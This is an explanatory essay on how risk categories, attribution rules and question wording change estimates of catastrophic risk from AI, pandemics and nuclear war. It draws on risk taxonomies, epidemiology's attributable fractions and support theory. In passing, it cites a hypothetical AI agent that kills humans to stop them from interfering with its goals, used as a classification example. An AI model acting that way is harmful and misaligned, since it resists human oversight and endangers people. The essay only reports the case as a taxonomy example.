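# How risk categories change estimates of catastrophic risk

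## What does a headline probability of catastrophe count?

A headline probability of catastrophe is a single published figure for the chance of a very large disaster, either from all causes combined or from one cause, such as nuclear war, a pandemic or artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers estimate it by extrapolating trends, building mathematical models or asking experts for their judgement. The results vary widely. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) cites an earlier report by Pamlin and Armstrong with probabilities from 0.00003% to 5% for different scenarios that could end in the irreversible collapse of civilisation.

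A headline probability of catastrophe means little until the reader knows which event it refers to. That event depends on how much harm counts as a catastrophe, over how many years, from which causes, and under what assumptions about the rest of the world, so changing any of these means estimating a different event.

### Harm, period, cause and conditions

The severity threshold is the least harm that counts as a catastrophe. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, quotes an estimate by Fan and colleagues that a pandemic killing at least 0.1% of humanity has a 1.6% chance of happening each year. In early 2022, 0.1% of humanity was about 7.8 million people. Covid-19 had killed more than that by one research institute's estimate (12.7 million) but fewer by the World Health Organization's official count (5.5 million), so people could disagree about whether such a pandemic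 had already happened. If the threshold were raised to a tenth of humanity, covid-19 would fall below it by any count. The 1.6% would then be only an upper limit on the annual probability, since every pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity also kills a thousandth of it.

Some authors use a far lower threshold. *A Taxonomy of Threats for Complex Risk Management* (Coburn, Bowman and colleagues, 2014), written with insurers and global companies in mind, lists types of events that could kill more than 1,000 people or destroy $10 billion worth of property.

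The length of the period matters as much. If the 1.6% holds every year and each year is independent, the chance of at least one such pandemic is 1 − 0.984¹⁰, or about 15%, in ten years and about 80% in a century. Baum gives two figures for the same risk of human extinction that differ even more. He uses a rule of thumb for events that have never happened, 1/(3n), where n is the number of periods that have passed without the event. Humanity has survived for roughly 200,000 years, so the chance of extinction is about 2 in a million per year if n is counted in years, or about 0.2% per millennium if n is counted in millennia.

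The wording of a question determines which causes count. The question "What is the chance that a pandemic kills a tenth of humanity by 2100?" covers animal viruses, laboratory escapes and weapons. Adding "natural" before "pandemic" excludes weapons and probably laboratory escapes. If the question is about catastrophes "caused by AI", someone has to decide how much AI must have contributed for a catastrophe to count.

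Conditions are the easiest of these choices to miss. A conditional probability is the chance of one thing assuming that another has happened. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the chance of extinction from a given danger as p = c × g × e, where c is the chance that the danger causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that such a catastrophe grows to global scale, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. With invented values of 10%, 20% and 1%, p is 0.02%. One author could report a 1% chance of extinction and another 0.02%, even though they differ only in whether they assume that the global catastrophe has happened. Other assumptions are harder to notice, such as that governments respond no better than they do today, or that no other disaster happens first.

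### Where to file an AI-made pathogen

Suppose a small group wants to kill as many people as it can. It uses an AI system to help design and make a pathogen, then releases it. The pandemic kills a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people.

A risk category is a named class of catastrophes, with a stated or unstated rule for what belongs in it. Suppose a terrorist group uses an AI system to make a pathogen that kills many people. This counts as terrorism if the rule sorts catastrophes by origin, as a pandemic if it sorts them by how the harm reaches people, and as "mass death short of extinction" if it sorts them by outcome alone. Whether it is also an AI catastrophe depends on how one treats the tool. Many people would say yes if the group could never have made the pathogen without the AI system, but would hesitate if the system only saved the group a few months.

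A case that fits two or more categories is an overlap case, and the rule for where to count it is an attribution rule. In probability theory, events are mutually exclusive when no two of them can happen together, and a set of categories is exhaustive when every possible case fits at least one of them. The list "AI, pandemics and terrorism" is neither exclusive nor exhaustive, because a pathogen that terrorists design with AI fits all three categories and an asteroid fits none. Adding an "other" category makes the list exhaustive, but making it exclusive also requires an attribution rule, such as "count each catastrophe under whatever physically kills people". That rule puts each catastrophe in only one category, but an asteroid strike and a pandemic could still both happen in the same century.

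The total risk is the probability that at least one catastrophe of the stated severity happens in the stated period, from any cause. It does not depend on how catastrophes are categorized, but the estimate for a single category does. For example, the estimate for AI can fall because a pathogen catastrophe previously counted under AI is now counted under pandemics.

Several research groups have tried to sort catastrophes systematically, but their schemes either leave open where the pathogen goes or place it differently.

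Coburn and colleagues, at the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, reviewed a thousand years of disasters and grouped them by "causal similarity", meaning that similar processes cause the events in each group. They identified 55 types of threat in eleven named families and added a twelfth family, "Other", for causes that nobody has recognised yet. Terrorism is in the family Political Violence. Human epidemics are in Disease Outbreak, which Coburn and colleagues describe in terms of pathogens evolving in nature, so a designed pathogen fits the description badly. They also drew up a grid of which families can trigger which others, and it shows that political violence can directly trigger a disease outbreak. Since they treat the families as roughly independent at the level of the initial trigger, the most natural reading puts the scenario under Political Violence, with the epidemic as a consequence.

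This is only an interpretation, though. The same authors suggest the opposite for attacks on nuclear power stations, which they would class as a sub-type of technological catastrophe. They acknowledge that some threats could fit more than one category and that their reviewers disagreed about which was best. They also note that they could have sorted threats by the system affected or by the mechanism of harm. Their list, which dates from 2014, has no separate type for AI.

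In *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), Avin, Wintle and colleagues describe each catastrophe by the critical system it disrupts (such as the climate, the human body or the food supply), how the failure spreads around the world, and how people fail to prevent or contain it. In this scenario, the pathogen attacks the body and spreads as what they call a biological replicator, helped by airports and other transport networks. Failures of prevention could lie with individuals, institutions or international oversight. The AI system probably belongs, if anywhere, in the earlier spread of dangerous know-how. Avin and colleagues mention that exchanging ideas and schematics online could enable somebody to release a home-grown pathogen. However, they list "bioengineered pathogen" and "weaponised artificial intelligence" as separate entries among their eight example scenarios. This scenario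 clearly fits the first and arguably fits the second too.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify dangers by which defence fails, and give each danger three labels. The origin label depends on how many people set the danger going and whether they foresaw or intended the harm. The scaling label describes how the damage becomes global, and the endgame label describes how it reaches the last survivors. One of their worked examples, terrorists who release an engineered pandemic, is almost the same as the scenario. They call it malicious in origin, cascading in its scaling (the damage grows through many moderate steps) and a vector risk in the endgame (people carry it wherever they go). In the version that kills a tenth of humanity, the pandemic doesn't reach the endgame, so the last label describes a threat that the survivors escaped.

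Another of their examples is an AI agent that learns unexpectedly fast and kills humans to stop them from interfering with its goals. It is labelled unseen because nobody foresaw the harm, leverage because a single step multiplied it, and agency because a deliberate actor hunts down the survivors. If the terrorists had used an AI system, a newspaper might call both cases AI catastrophes, yet they share no label. Small changes to the story can also change a case's labels. If researchers had made the same pathogen for an experiment and lost control of it, the origin would be an accident, even with the same number of dead.

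Giving a case several labels does little harm for the purposes these schemes were designed to serve. Avin and colleagues were looking for measures that help against several threats, such as ways of producing food without sunlight, which would be useful after an asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption or a nuclear war. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues wanted to know at which stage people could intervene. The overlap becomes a problem when someone assigns a probability to each label and treats the labels as separate dangers.

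### Natural and human-made risks

One of the most common divisions is between natural and human-made risks, and its appeal comes largely from humanity's survival record. Humanity has lived with asteroids and volcanoes for 200,000 years, so their chance of causing extinction in any one year is presumably tiny. Nuclear weapons date only from 1945, so the long record doesn't apply to them. Baum puts the 77 years between 1945 and his paper into the same 1/(3n) rule and gets about 4 in a thousand per year, about three orders of magnitude higher than for natural risks. Much of that gap reflects how short the nuclear record is, because the rule gives a high probability for anything new, even if it is harmless.

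Baum questions the division between natural and human-made risks because risk depends on exposure (who is in the way) and vulnerability (how badly it hurts them) as well as the natural hazard, and people have greatly changed both. A solar storm like that of 1859 would have done almost no harm to hunter-gatherers, but it could do great damage to a society that runs on electricity. Baum counts seven occasions between 1990 and 2018 when an object from space hit the atmosphere and prompted a military reaction. If a government mistook such an explosion for an attack and launched its missiles, a natural event would have triggered a nuclear war. Pandemics are even harder to classify, since viruses cross into humans through contact with wildlife and in factory farms, then spread through air travel. Exploding stars are the only natural hazard he surveys in which people play no part. He tentatively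 suggests that it may help to abandon the distinction altogether.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues keep "natural" as a class of origin because finding and deflecting asteroids is a different job from stopping terrorists. But they grant that any account of how a natural risk materialises must also explain why human prevention failed, so their position is closer to Baum's than it looks. Baum's argument seems to be a strong objection to using a hazard's origin to decide which deaths a figure includes, but a weak objection to recording that origin. Suppose the group in the scenario had asked its AI system which animal virus was the most dangerous, altered it slightly and released it near a market. Investigators might never learn that people were involved, and the outbreak would then be counted in favour of a forecast for "natural pandemics" whose author meant to exclude such cases.

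### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

Outcomes also need definitions, because writers often use the terms for them loosely. Greaves (2023) shows in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that even "extinction" needs a more careful definition. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only premature extinction is a catastrophe, and the gradual evolution of humans into another species need not be one. Her revised definition is the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth.

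The term "existential catastrophe" covers extinction and also outcomes that would be about as bad for humanity's whole future. Greaves's examples include a pandemic that leaves a small population living at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning, and a worldwide dictatorship that nobody can ever remove. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord define an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves objects that "potential" is unclear. If it means the best future that is still possible, then a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown has not destroyed any potential, which seems wrong. She prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, where "large" might mean 50% or 90%. Expected value is the average value of all possible futures, each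 weighted by its probability.

The choice of definition can change a published estimate. Suppose the survivors of the AI-made pandemic have a 2% chance of never rebuilding. Under the expected-value definition, the pandemic is not an existential catastrophe, because it reduces the expected value of the future by only about 2%, though a later collapse might be one. Greaves also considers a definition based on what actually happens. Under that definition, the pandemic has a 2% chance of being an existential catastrophe, though nobody could be certain whether it was one until long afterwards.

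There is no agreed threshold for global catastrophe. Avin and colleagues mean events that could kill a significant portion of humanity, while Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mean damage on a scale that might threaten the future of civilisation. Baum defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of a significant loss in the long-term value of civilisation. He treats any difference between global catastrophic risk and existential risk as unimportant for his purposes, so his "global catastrophe" is close to what Greaves calls existential.

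The death of a tenth of humanity is a global catastrophe by Avin and colleagues' definition, but it is not extinction. Similarly, *Extinction of the human species* concludes that pandemics and nuclear war in general are dangerous enough to justify strong efforts at prevention, but that how plausible they are as causes of extinction remains unclear. Whether the scenario counts as existential depends on whether humanity would recover, and experts disagree about that. Baum reports that Bostrom and Ord think survivors of a collapse would very probably rebuild, while his own more detailed analysis with colleagues is less hopeful. A forecaster who gives the AI-made pandemic a 1% chance this century could therefore enter 1% in a table of global catastrophes, 0% in a table of extinctions, and almost any figure between the two in a table of existential catastrophes.

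## How can moving a case change the figures when the danger has not changed?

Suppose that a panel of forecasters publishes, every January, the chance of a global catastrophe in the next fifty years. The panel distinguishes five kinds of catastrophe and gives each a chance (all the numbers are invented):

| Kind of catastrophe | Chance |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 3% |
| Pathogen alone | 2% |
| AI-assisted pathogen | 2% |
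| Nuclear war alone | 1% |
| AI-triggered nuclear war | 1% |
| Total risk | 9% |

"AI alone" means an AI system kills people by some means other than a pathogen or a nuclear weapon. "AI-assisted pathogen" means a small group designs a pathogen with an AI system's help. The panel considers only the first catastrophe. Only one kind can come first, so the five kinds are mutually exclusive and their chances add up to 9%.

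Most readers will want three figures, for AI, pathogens and nuclear war. Two of the five kinds are overlap cases, together worth 3 percentage points, so the panel needs an attribution rule before it can produce those figures. Here are four it might use:

| Attribution rule | AI | Pathogens | Nuclear war | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every involved cause | 6% | 4% | 2% | 12% |
| Sort by means of harm | 3% | 4% | 2% | 9% |
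| Sort by originating cause | 6% | 2% | 1% | 9% |
| Leave overlap cases to another team | 3% | 2% | 1% | 6% |

The danger is the same in all four rows. Under the rule that counts every involved cause, the AI-assisted pathogen appears under both AI and pathogens, and the AI-triggered war appears under both AI and nuclear war. Each figure correctly gives the chance of a catastrophe in which that cause plays a part, but adding the figures counts both cases twice, so the sum is 3 points higher than the total risk.

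Sorting cases by the means of harm puts each one under whatever physically kills people, while sorting by originating cause puts it under the earliest cause in the chain that has a category. Under the second rule, the AI-assisted pathogen would probably go under terrorism if the panel had that category, but the earliest cause with a category on this list is AI. The figures sum to exactly 9% under both rules, even though the figure for AI is twice as high under one as under the other. So checking that the figures add up to the total can't show which rule produced them.

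The omission in the last row can happen even when everyone acts reasonably. Suppose three teams write the estimates. The AI team sorts by means of harm because it considers an engineered plague a matter for biologists. The pathogen team sorts by originating cause because it considers the same plague a misuse of AI, and the nuclear team reasons the same way about a war that an AI system sets off. Each team's rule is defensible, but no team counts these cases, so 3 points of risk are missing from the total. If the teams swap rules, they count the same 3 points twice, as in the first row.

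All of these AI figures fit one formula. Let *a* be the chance of a catastrophe from AI alone, *o* the chance of an overlap case involving AI, and *w* the fraction of those overlap cases that the rule credits to AI. The reported figure is then

*reported AI risk = a + w × o*

With *a* and *o* both at 3%, the figure for AI can be anything from 3% (*w* = 0) to 6% (*w* = 1). Splitting each overlap case equally between its two causes gives 4.5% for AI, 3% for pathogens and 1.5% for nuclear war. These add up to 9%, but an equal split is no better founded than any other as a description of what causes what.

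Published estimates often leave *w* unstated. Toby Ord puts the chance that "unaligned artificial intelligence" causes an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at about 1 in 10, and the chance that nuclear war does at about 1 in 1,000. MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, could not tell whether the AI figure includes AI systems that faithfully serve a malicious user, or systems that destabilise nuclear strategy as a by-product of their intended function. Suppose wars set off by AI add a 1 in 1,000 chance of existential catastrophe that neither of Ord's figures includes. Counting them under AI would raise the AI figure from 10% to 10.1%, while counting them under nuclear war would double the nuclear figure from 0.1% to 0.2%. Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, so even a doubling is within his stated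 uncertainty.

### A falling figure for a growing danger

A year later, the panel raises its estimate for AI alone from 3% to 4% and leaves the other four kinds unchanged. The total risk is now 10%. During that year the panel also switched from sorting by originating cause to sorting by means of harm, perhaps because the hospitals that use its figures want to know what they will have to treat.

| | AI | Pathogens | Nuclear war | Total risk |
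|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, by originating cause | 6% | 2% | 1% | 9% |
| Year 2, by means of harm | 4% | 4% | 2% | 10% |
| Year 2, if the old rule had stayed | 7% | 2% | 1% | 10% |

A newspaper could accurately report that the panel's figure for AI risk has fallen by a third. If its readers conclude that AI has become safer, that is false reassurance, because the danger from AI has grown by a point. The fall of 2 points is the sum of two changes:

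*change in reported AI risk = (a₂ − a₁) + (w₂o₂ − w₁o₁) = (4 − 3) + (0 − 3) = −2*

The first bracket is the change in the danger from AI alone. The second combines any change in the chance of the overlap cases with any change in the rule. Here that chance stayed the same, so the whole −3 comes from the rule.

The formula also shows how large an increase the new rule could have hidden. When cases are sorted by means of harm, the AI figure is the chance of AI alone. Even if that chance had risen from 3% to 5.9%, and the total to 11.9%, the reported AI figure would still have been lower than the year before. The more the categories overlap, the larger the real increase that a change of rule can hide.

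Readers of the other two columns would make the opposite mistake, because the figures for pathogens and nuclear war have both doubled although neither danger has changed. It might be sensible for a government to move money from AI safety to vaccine factories, but these figures would not be evidence for doing so.

The total is correct in both years because the panel gets it by adding the five exclusive kinds. Adding the three published figures would be less reliable. If the panel had counted overlap cases under each of their causes in the first year and left them out in the second, the sum would have dropped from 12% to 7% while the total risk rose from 9% to 10%.

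### What the category figures imply about the total

Outsiders usually see the category figures without the five rows behind them. How much they can infer about the total depends on the overlap.

Let A be the event that a catastrophe involving AI happens, and B the event that one involving a pathogen happens. There are three ways for at least one of these events to happen: A without B, with probability *x*; B without A, with probability *y*; or both, with probability *z*. Then P(A) = *x* + *z* and P(B) = *y* + *z*. Adding the two gives *x* + *y* + 2*z*, which counts *z* twice, while the chance of A or B is *x* + *y* + *z*. Subtracting the extra *z* gives the inclusion–exclusion formula:

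*P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)*

In the first year, the chance of a catastrophe involving AI is 6%, the chance of one involving a pathogen is 4%, and the chance of one involving both is 2%. The chance of one involving either is therefore 6 + 4 − 2 = 8%. For three categories, the formula subtracts the overlap of each pair, then adds back any case that belongs to all three, because the subtractions remove it one time too many. No case on the panel's list belongs to all three, so the total is the sum of the three categories minus the overlaps, or 12 − 2 − 1 = 9%.

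Someone who doesn't know *z* can still put limits on the answer. Since *z* can't be negative, the chance of A or B is at most the sum of the two figures (and never more than 100%). Since *z* can't exceed either P(A) or P(B), the chance of A or B is at least the larger of them. The same reasoning works for any number of categories:

*largest category figure ≤ total risk ≤ sum of the category figures*

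If the figures are 6%, 4% and 2%, the total must be between 6% and 12%. It would be 6% if every pathogen catastrophe and every nuclear war involved AI, and 12% if no catastrophe had more than one of the three causes. Such ranges are often too wide to be very useful. Ten categories at 1% each, for example, could give a total anywhere from 1% to 10%.

The upper limit also holds only if every catastrophe belongs to at least one category. When the teams leave overlap cases to each other, their figures sum to 6%, but the total is 9%. An asteroid strike would break the limit in the same way, because the list has no catch-all category for it. The lower limit doesn't depend on this condition. If 4% is a sound estimate for some set of catastrophes, the chance of any catastrophe at all is at least 4%, whatever the other categories leave out.

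A reader therefore has to know the attribution rule before combining the figures. If three categories are given 6%, 4% and 2%, the total is exactly 12% when the categories are exclusive and exhaustive, but it could be as low as 6% when they overlap.

### One catastrophe with two causes, or two catastrophes

The term P(A and B) covers both a single catastrophe with two causes, like the AI-assisted pathogen, and two separate catastrophes in the same period, such as a natural pandemic in one decade and a nuclear war in the next. The panel has avoided the second situation by asking only about the first catastrophe to occur. Most published forecasts estimate the probability that each catastrophe will happen at all, so the term includes both situations.

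Separate catastrophes are easy to handle if they are independent, meaning that one of them happening doesn't change the chance of the others. The chance of escaping them all is then the product of the chances of escaping each, and the total risk is whatever remains:

*total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)*

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, consider a planner who spends a fixed budget on several independent dangers and tries to maximize this product. They argue that the main concern is whether any of the dangers happens, because a second existential catastrophe would matter much less than the first. In one of their examples, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one danger and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% does more for the chance of surviving both than raising the 40% to 80%, since 9% × 40% is 3.6%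 and 4% × 80% is 3.2%. A planner who added up the improvements would choose the 40-point gain over the 5-point one.

At the panel's much lower levels of risk, multiplying and adding give nearly the same answer. If the panel's five kinds were independent events that could happen in the same fifty years, with the same chances as before, the total would be 8.7% instead of 9%. The gap grows with the risks. For ten independent dangers at 20% each, adding gives 200%, which can't be a probability, while the product formula gives 89%.

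This formula can give the wrong total when categories share cases. Applied to 6%, 4% and 2%, it gives 11.6%, when the true total is 9%. If AI and pathogen catastrophes were independent, the probability of both would be 6% × 4%, or 0.24%. In the panel's example it is 2%, about eight times as much, because a single event counts as both. An analyst might think the formula removes all the double counting, but it removes only the small part that comes from separate events coinciding.

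*A10 Math* explains the calculations behind a forecasting tool that estimates the chance that "business-as-usual" has ended by a given date, either because a disaster has happened or because someone has created AI. The tool adds the two probabilities and subtracts the chance of both (inclusion–exclusion). It calculates the chance of both by assuming that the two events are independent. With invented inputs of 20% for disaster and 50% for AI, the result is 60%. Without that assumption, the result could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. If AI makes disasters more likely, the two events will tend to happen together and the result will be below 60%. If a disaster would set AI research back by decades, the two are less likely to happen together and the result will be above 60%.

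A link between AI and disaster lowers the total here because the 20% and the 50% stay fixed, so any additional cases where both happen must come out of the cases where only one does. A newly discovered way for AI to cause disasters, however, would raise the 20% itself.

### Why attributable shares can exceed 100%

Most diseases have several causes, so epidemiologists have long dealt with overlap cases. They usually calculate the attributable fraction, the proportion of cases that would not have occurred without a given exposure, such as smoking.

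Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, illustrate this with invented rates of head and neck cancer. The yearly rates per 100,000 people are 1 for those who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for those who only drink, 4 for those who only smoke and 12 for those who do both. If the people who do both had never smoked, their rate would have been 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of their 12 cases, or 75%. If they had never drunk alcohol, it would have been 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67%. The shares add up to 142% because some cases occurred only because the person both smoked and drank, and those cases count toward both shares.

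*On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) gives an example of 1,000 people who smoke and have also worked with asbestos, of whom 35 get lung cancer. Of these cases, 21 needed both exposures, 9 needed only smoking, 4 needed only asbestos, and 1 would have happened anyway. Removing smoking would prevent 30 cases (86%), and removing asbestos would prevent 25 (71%, though the manuscript prints 61%). These shares sum to 157% because the 21 cases that needed both exposures are counted in each. Removing both exposures would prevent only 34 of the 35 cases (30 + 25 − 21).

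Such sums have no upper limit. *The causal pie model* uses Rothman's example of a lamp that needs a bulb, a wire, a switch, a power grid and a power source. If any one is missing, there is no light, so each is 100% responsible and the total is 500%. A medical example is phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that can cause intellectual disability. It requires a faulty gene, so it is entirely genetic, but a suitable diet prevents the disability, so it is also entirely environmental.

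People have drawn wrong conclusions by forgetting this. Rothman and Greenland recall an unpublished paper from the 1970s in which scientists at the US National Institutes of Health attributed as much as 40% of cancer to exposures at work. Critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other factors already accounted for most cancers, leaving much less than 40% for work. The 40% may well have been too high, but the critics' argument didn't establish that, because a cancer that needed both smoking and asbestos counts towards both shares. A reader could make the same mistake with the panel's first-year figures. The total is 9%, with AI at 6% and pathogens at 4%, so the reader might conclude that no room is left for nuclear war, although its figure under the same rule is 2%.

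Warning readers doesn't necessarily prevent the error. *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health* (Krieger, 2017) traces the history of a table of the causes of cancer that Richard Doll and Richard Peto drew up for the US government in 1981. The table's best estimates, including 30% for tobacco and 35% for diet, add up to 97%. Doll and Peto knew that the shares overlapped and said they hoped nobody would add them together, but many people still read the table as a division of all cancers. When Peto published nearly the same figures in 1985, he added a line giving the total as "200 or more" and a note that the listed figures came to about 100 by mere coincidence.

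Attributable fractions can't be added into a total, but they are useful for deciding what to do. Suppose that perfect controls on AI would prevent every catastrophe in which AI plays a part. In the panel's first year, they would cut the total risk from 9% to 3%, and the 6% figure measures this reduction. Perfect controls on pathogens would cut the total from 9% to 5%. Doing both would cut it to 1%, a reduction of 8 points rather than 10, because either set of controls would stop the AI-assisted pathogen. For the same reason, AI controls would cut the risk by 6 points if a government has done nothing about pathogens, but by only 4 if it already has perfect pathogen controls.

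The WHO's *Tackling global health risks prevents premature deaths* concludes that when a death has several risk factors, reducing any of them may prevent it. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost*, a study of smoking's burden on Canadian hospitals, likewise treats overlap between risk factors as an opportunity, because it gives health services more than one way to prevent the same illness.

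Figures that add up neatly are worse for this purpose. If the panel sorts by means of harm, it reports 3% for AI. A finance ministry could easily take that as the most that AI controls could achieve, when they could achieve twice as much. *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research* makes a similar criticism of the Global Burden of Disease study, which measures ill health around the world. The study assigns each loss of health to a single "proximal" cause. This makes the causes look independent, but removing one rarely reduces ill health by exactly the amount listed beside it.

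Attributable fractions also have a weakness, because they depend on what would have happened without the cause. If the terrorists could have made their pathogen without an AI system, AI controls would not have prevented the pandemic, even though AI was involved, and 6% overstates what AI controls can do. Pearce and Greenland show that population data may not settle such questions. Suppose two people are both exposed to two hazards and both fall ill. Either hazard alone may have been enough to make the first person ill, while the second fell ill only because of both together. Or one hazard may have harmed only the first person and the other only the second. In both versions, removing either hazard would have prevented one of the two illnesses, so each hazard has a share of 50% and the shares sum to 100%. Krieger's claim that the shares of different causes must sum to more than 100% is therefore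 too strong, and a sum of 100% doesn't prove that the causes acted separately.

Researchers who need a combined figure have to model the overlap. *Incident type 2 diabetes attributable to suboptimal diet in 184 countries* combines the shares for different foods by multiplying the fractions of cases that would remain, just as the formula for independent catastrophes multiplies chances of survival. For the smokers who drink, this method gives 1 − (25% × 33%), or about 92%, which is correct because removing both habits would prevent 11 of their 12 cases. It works there because each habit multiplies the rate by the same factor whether or not the other is present, which needn't be true elsewhere. For the panel's three categories, the same method gives 86%, although removing all three causes would prevent every catastrophe on the panel's list.

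*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* gives a weight to each combination of causes rather than to each cause, so illnesses that need both smoking and asbestos form a separate class and the weights sum to exactly 100%. The panel's original table does the same for catastrophes, with the AI-assisted pathogen on its own line at 2%.

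## Do people judge a danger differently when it is divided differently?

In the panel's invented example, the forecasters moved the overlap cases from one column to another without changing their minds about them. But a new list of categories can also change how likely people judge an event to be. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s, mostly with everyday questions such as why a car won't start or which day of the week will be hottest. More recently, computer scientists have run similar tests on language models.

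### Failures that are missing from the list

Engineers use a fault tree to set out what could go wrong with a system, with one branch for each kind of failure. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people trees of reasons a car might fail to start. The trees had between four and eight branches, including one for "all other problems". The researchers left some branches out and asked how likely each remaining one was to be the cause.

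Removing branches from the diagram doesn't change why cars fail. If the missing branches had accounted for 30% of failures, for example, the share given to "all other problems" should have risen by 30 percentage points. In the experiment it rose by too little, and the summary of *Fault Trees* describes people as "quite insensitive" to the omissions. When the shares have to add up to 100%, the rest of the missing probability goes to the specific branches still shown.

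The number of branches seems to have mattered more than the amount of detail in each. Adding detail to the tree had only small effects, but splitting one branch into two made that kind of failure seem more important.

A list of catastrophes usually has a catch-all category too. If forecasters treat it as people treated the one in the car diagram, they will assign too little probability to "other", and dividing AI into "misuse" and "loss of control" will raise AI's combined share. Nobody has experience of most of the catastrophes on such a list, whereas drivers have some experience of cars that won't start.

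### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler proposed an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If A is the description in question and B is the alternative, the judged probability of A is

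*P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))*

where *s* stands for support. Suppose a forecaster considers whether a pandemic will kill a tenth of humanity this century. With a support of 1 for "a pandemic" and 9 for "no such pandemic", the judged probability is 10%. Now someone rewords the question as "a natural outbreak, a laboratory accident or an attack". The list reminds the forecaster of possibilities that the word "pandemic" hadn't brought to mind, and support rises to 1.5. The judged probability is then 1.5/10.5, or about 14%, although the event is the same.

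This rise is the unpacking effect, and it also works in reverse. If the question instead lists ways humanity might escape, such as a fast vaccine or a virus that weakens as it spreads, the alternative gains support. If that support rose to 12, the pandemic's judged probability would fall to 1/13, or about 8%.

According to the theory, a person's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%, because both have the same denominator. Judgments become inconsistent when there are three or more possibilities. In the causes-of-death study, people judged the probability that someone had died of heart disease, of cancer or of some other natural cause. The three probabilities tended to add up to more than the probability they gave for "natural causes". When people consider heart disease on its own, they group every other cause into one vague alternative and give it too little support.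 The same happens when they consider cancer or the remaining causes.

Tversky and Koehler found that the excess was larger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies. A forecaster can judge deaths as a frequency by imagining a hundred people and asking how many died of cancer. This is harder for a catastrophe that has never happened, so catastrophe forecasters may show the effect more than people who judge causes of death.

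Rottenstreich and Tversky revised the theory in 1997. If a hypothesis H consists of two exclusive parts, H₁ and H₂, the revised rule is

*s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂)*

The first inequality concerns a single question, whose answer may rise when the wording lists the parts. The second compares that answer with the total when people judge each part separately. The original theory treated these two quantities as equal. In the pandemic example, support might be 1 for the bare word, 1.5 for the list, and 2 in total when the forecaster considers each route separately. The revision matters for surveys because a question that lists several causes can give a different result from a series of questions about one cause each, even if they cover the same events.

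People sometimes value insurance against part of a risk more highly than insurance against all of it. Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* describes an experiment by Johnson and colleagues, who asked business students about to travel to Bangkok what they would pay for terrorism insurance. Separate groups offered an average of $17.19 to cover the flight home, $13.90 for the flights both ways, and $7.44 for the complete trip. A flight home is easier to picture than a whole trip, which seems to have raised the offers even though insurance for the complete trip would include that flight.

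### Examples that lower the figure

Mentioning an event's parts doesn't always raise its judged probability. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, varied which examples they mentioned. Typical examples had no effect, and atypical ones lowered the judged probability. Support theory could not explain either result.

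In an earlier experiment of this kind, students gave a higher probability to "death from a natural cause" than to "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause", although the two phrases cover the same deaths. This may be because the examples narrow what readers have in mind. Someone who reads "asthma, the flu" may think of minor illnesses that occasionally kill, and forget about heart disease.

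This evidence counts against the first inequality, since it concerns examples within a single question, but it has little bearing on the second. People can give too much probability in total when they judge each cause separately, even if listing examples within one question has no effect or lowers the answer. For catastrophe forecasts, it is therefore safer to predict that separate questions will produce too high a total than that examples will raise an estimate. The effect of examples probably depends on which ones the question includes. A question about "AI catastrophes, such as a failure of the software that controls dams" might well draw lower answers than one about "AI catastrophes", because few people would think of dams first.

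### The pull towards equal shares

Someone who knows nothing about ten candidates for a prize might give each a 10% chance. Psychologists call this starting point an ignorance prior. It depends on how many possibilities the person has in mind, and the wording of a question can change that number. If people start from equal shares and adjust too little, their probabilities will depend on how the possibilities are listed, an effect called partition dependence.

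Fox and Rottenstreich demonstrated this effect in 2003 with small groups of students. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of their studies online with 603 Americans, after publishing their analysis plan. Half of the participants read questions that suggested two outcomes, such as whether Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week. The other half read questions that suggested more outcomes, such as whether the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. Dividing the probability equally among the outcomes gives Sunday a chance of one in two with the first wording and one in seven with the second. The average answers were as follows.

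| Event | Yes-or-no wording | List wording | Equal share in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of next week | 31.9% | 26.7% | 14% |
| Michigan wins the scoring title in a seven-team lacrosse league | 27.7% | 25.1% | 14% |
| IBM's share price rises most among 30 companies | 19.8% | 18.0% | 3% |
| The warmest day of next week is a weekday | 56.8% | 66.9% | 71% |
| An applicant gets one of 10 jobs for which 100 people have applied | 59.9% | 47.5% | 10% |

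In every row, the list wording moved the average towards the equal share. The weekday question is a useful check because its equal share is above one half, and the list wording raised the answers to it. The differences were mostly smaller than in the original studies. The IBM difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and the lacrosse difference was statistically significant in one test but not in another.

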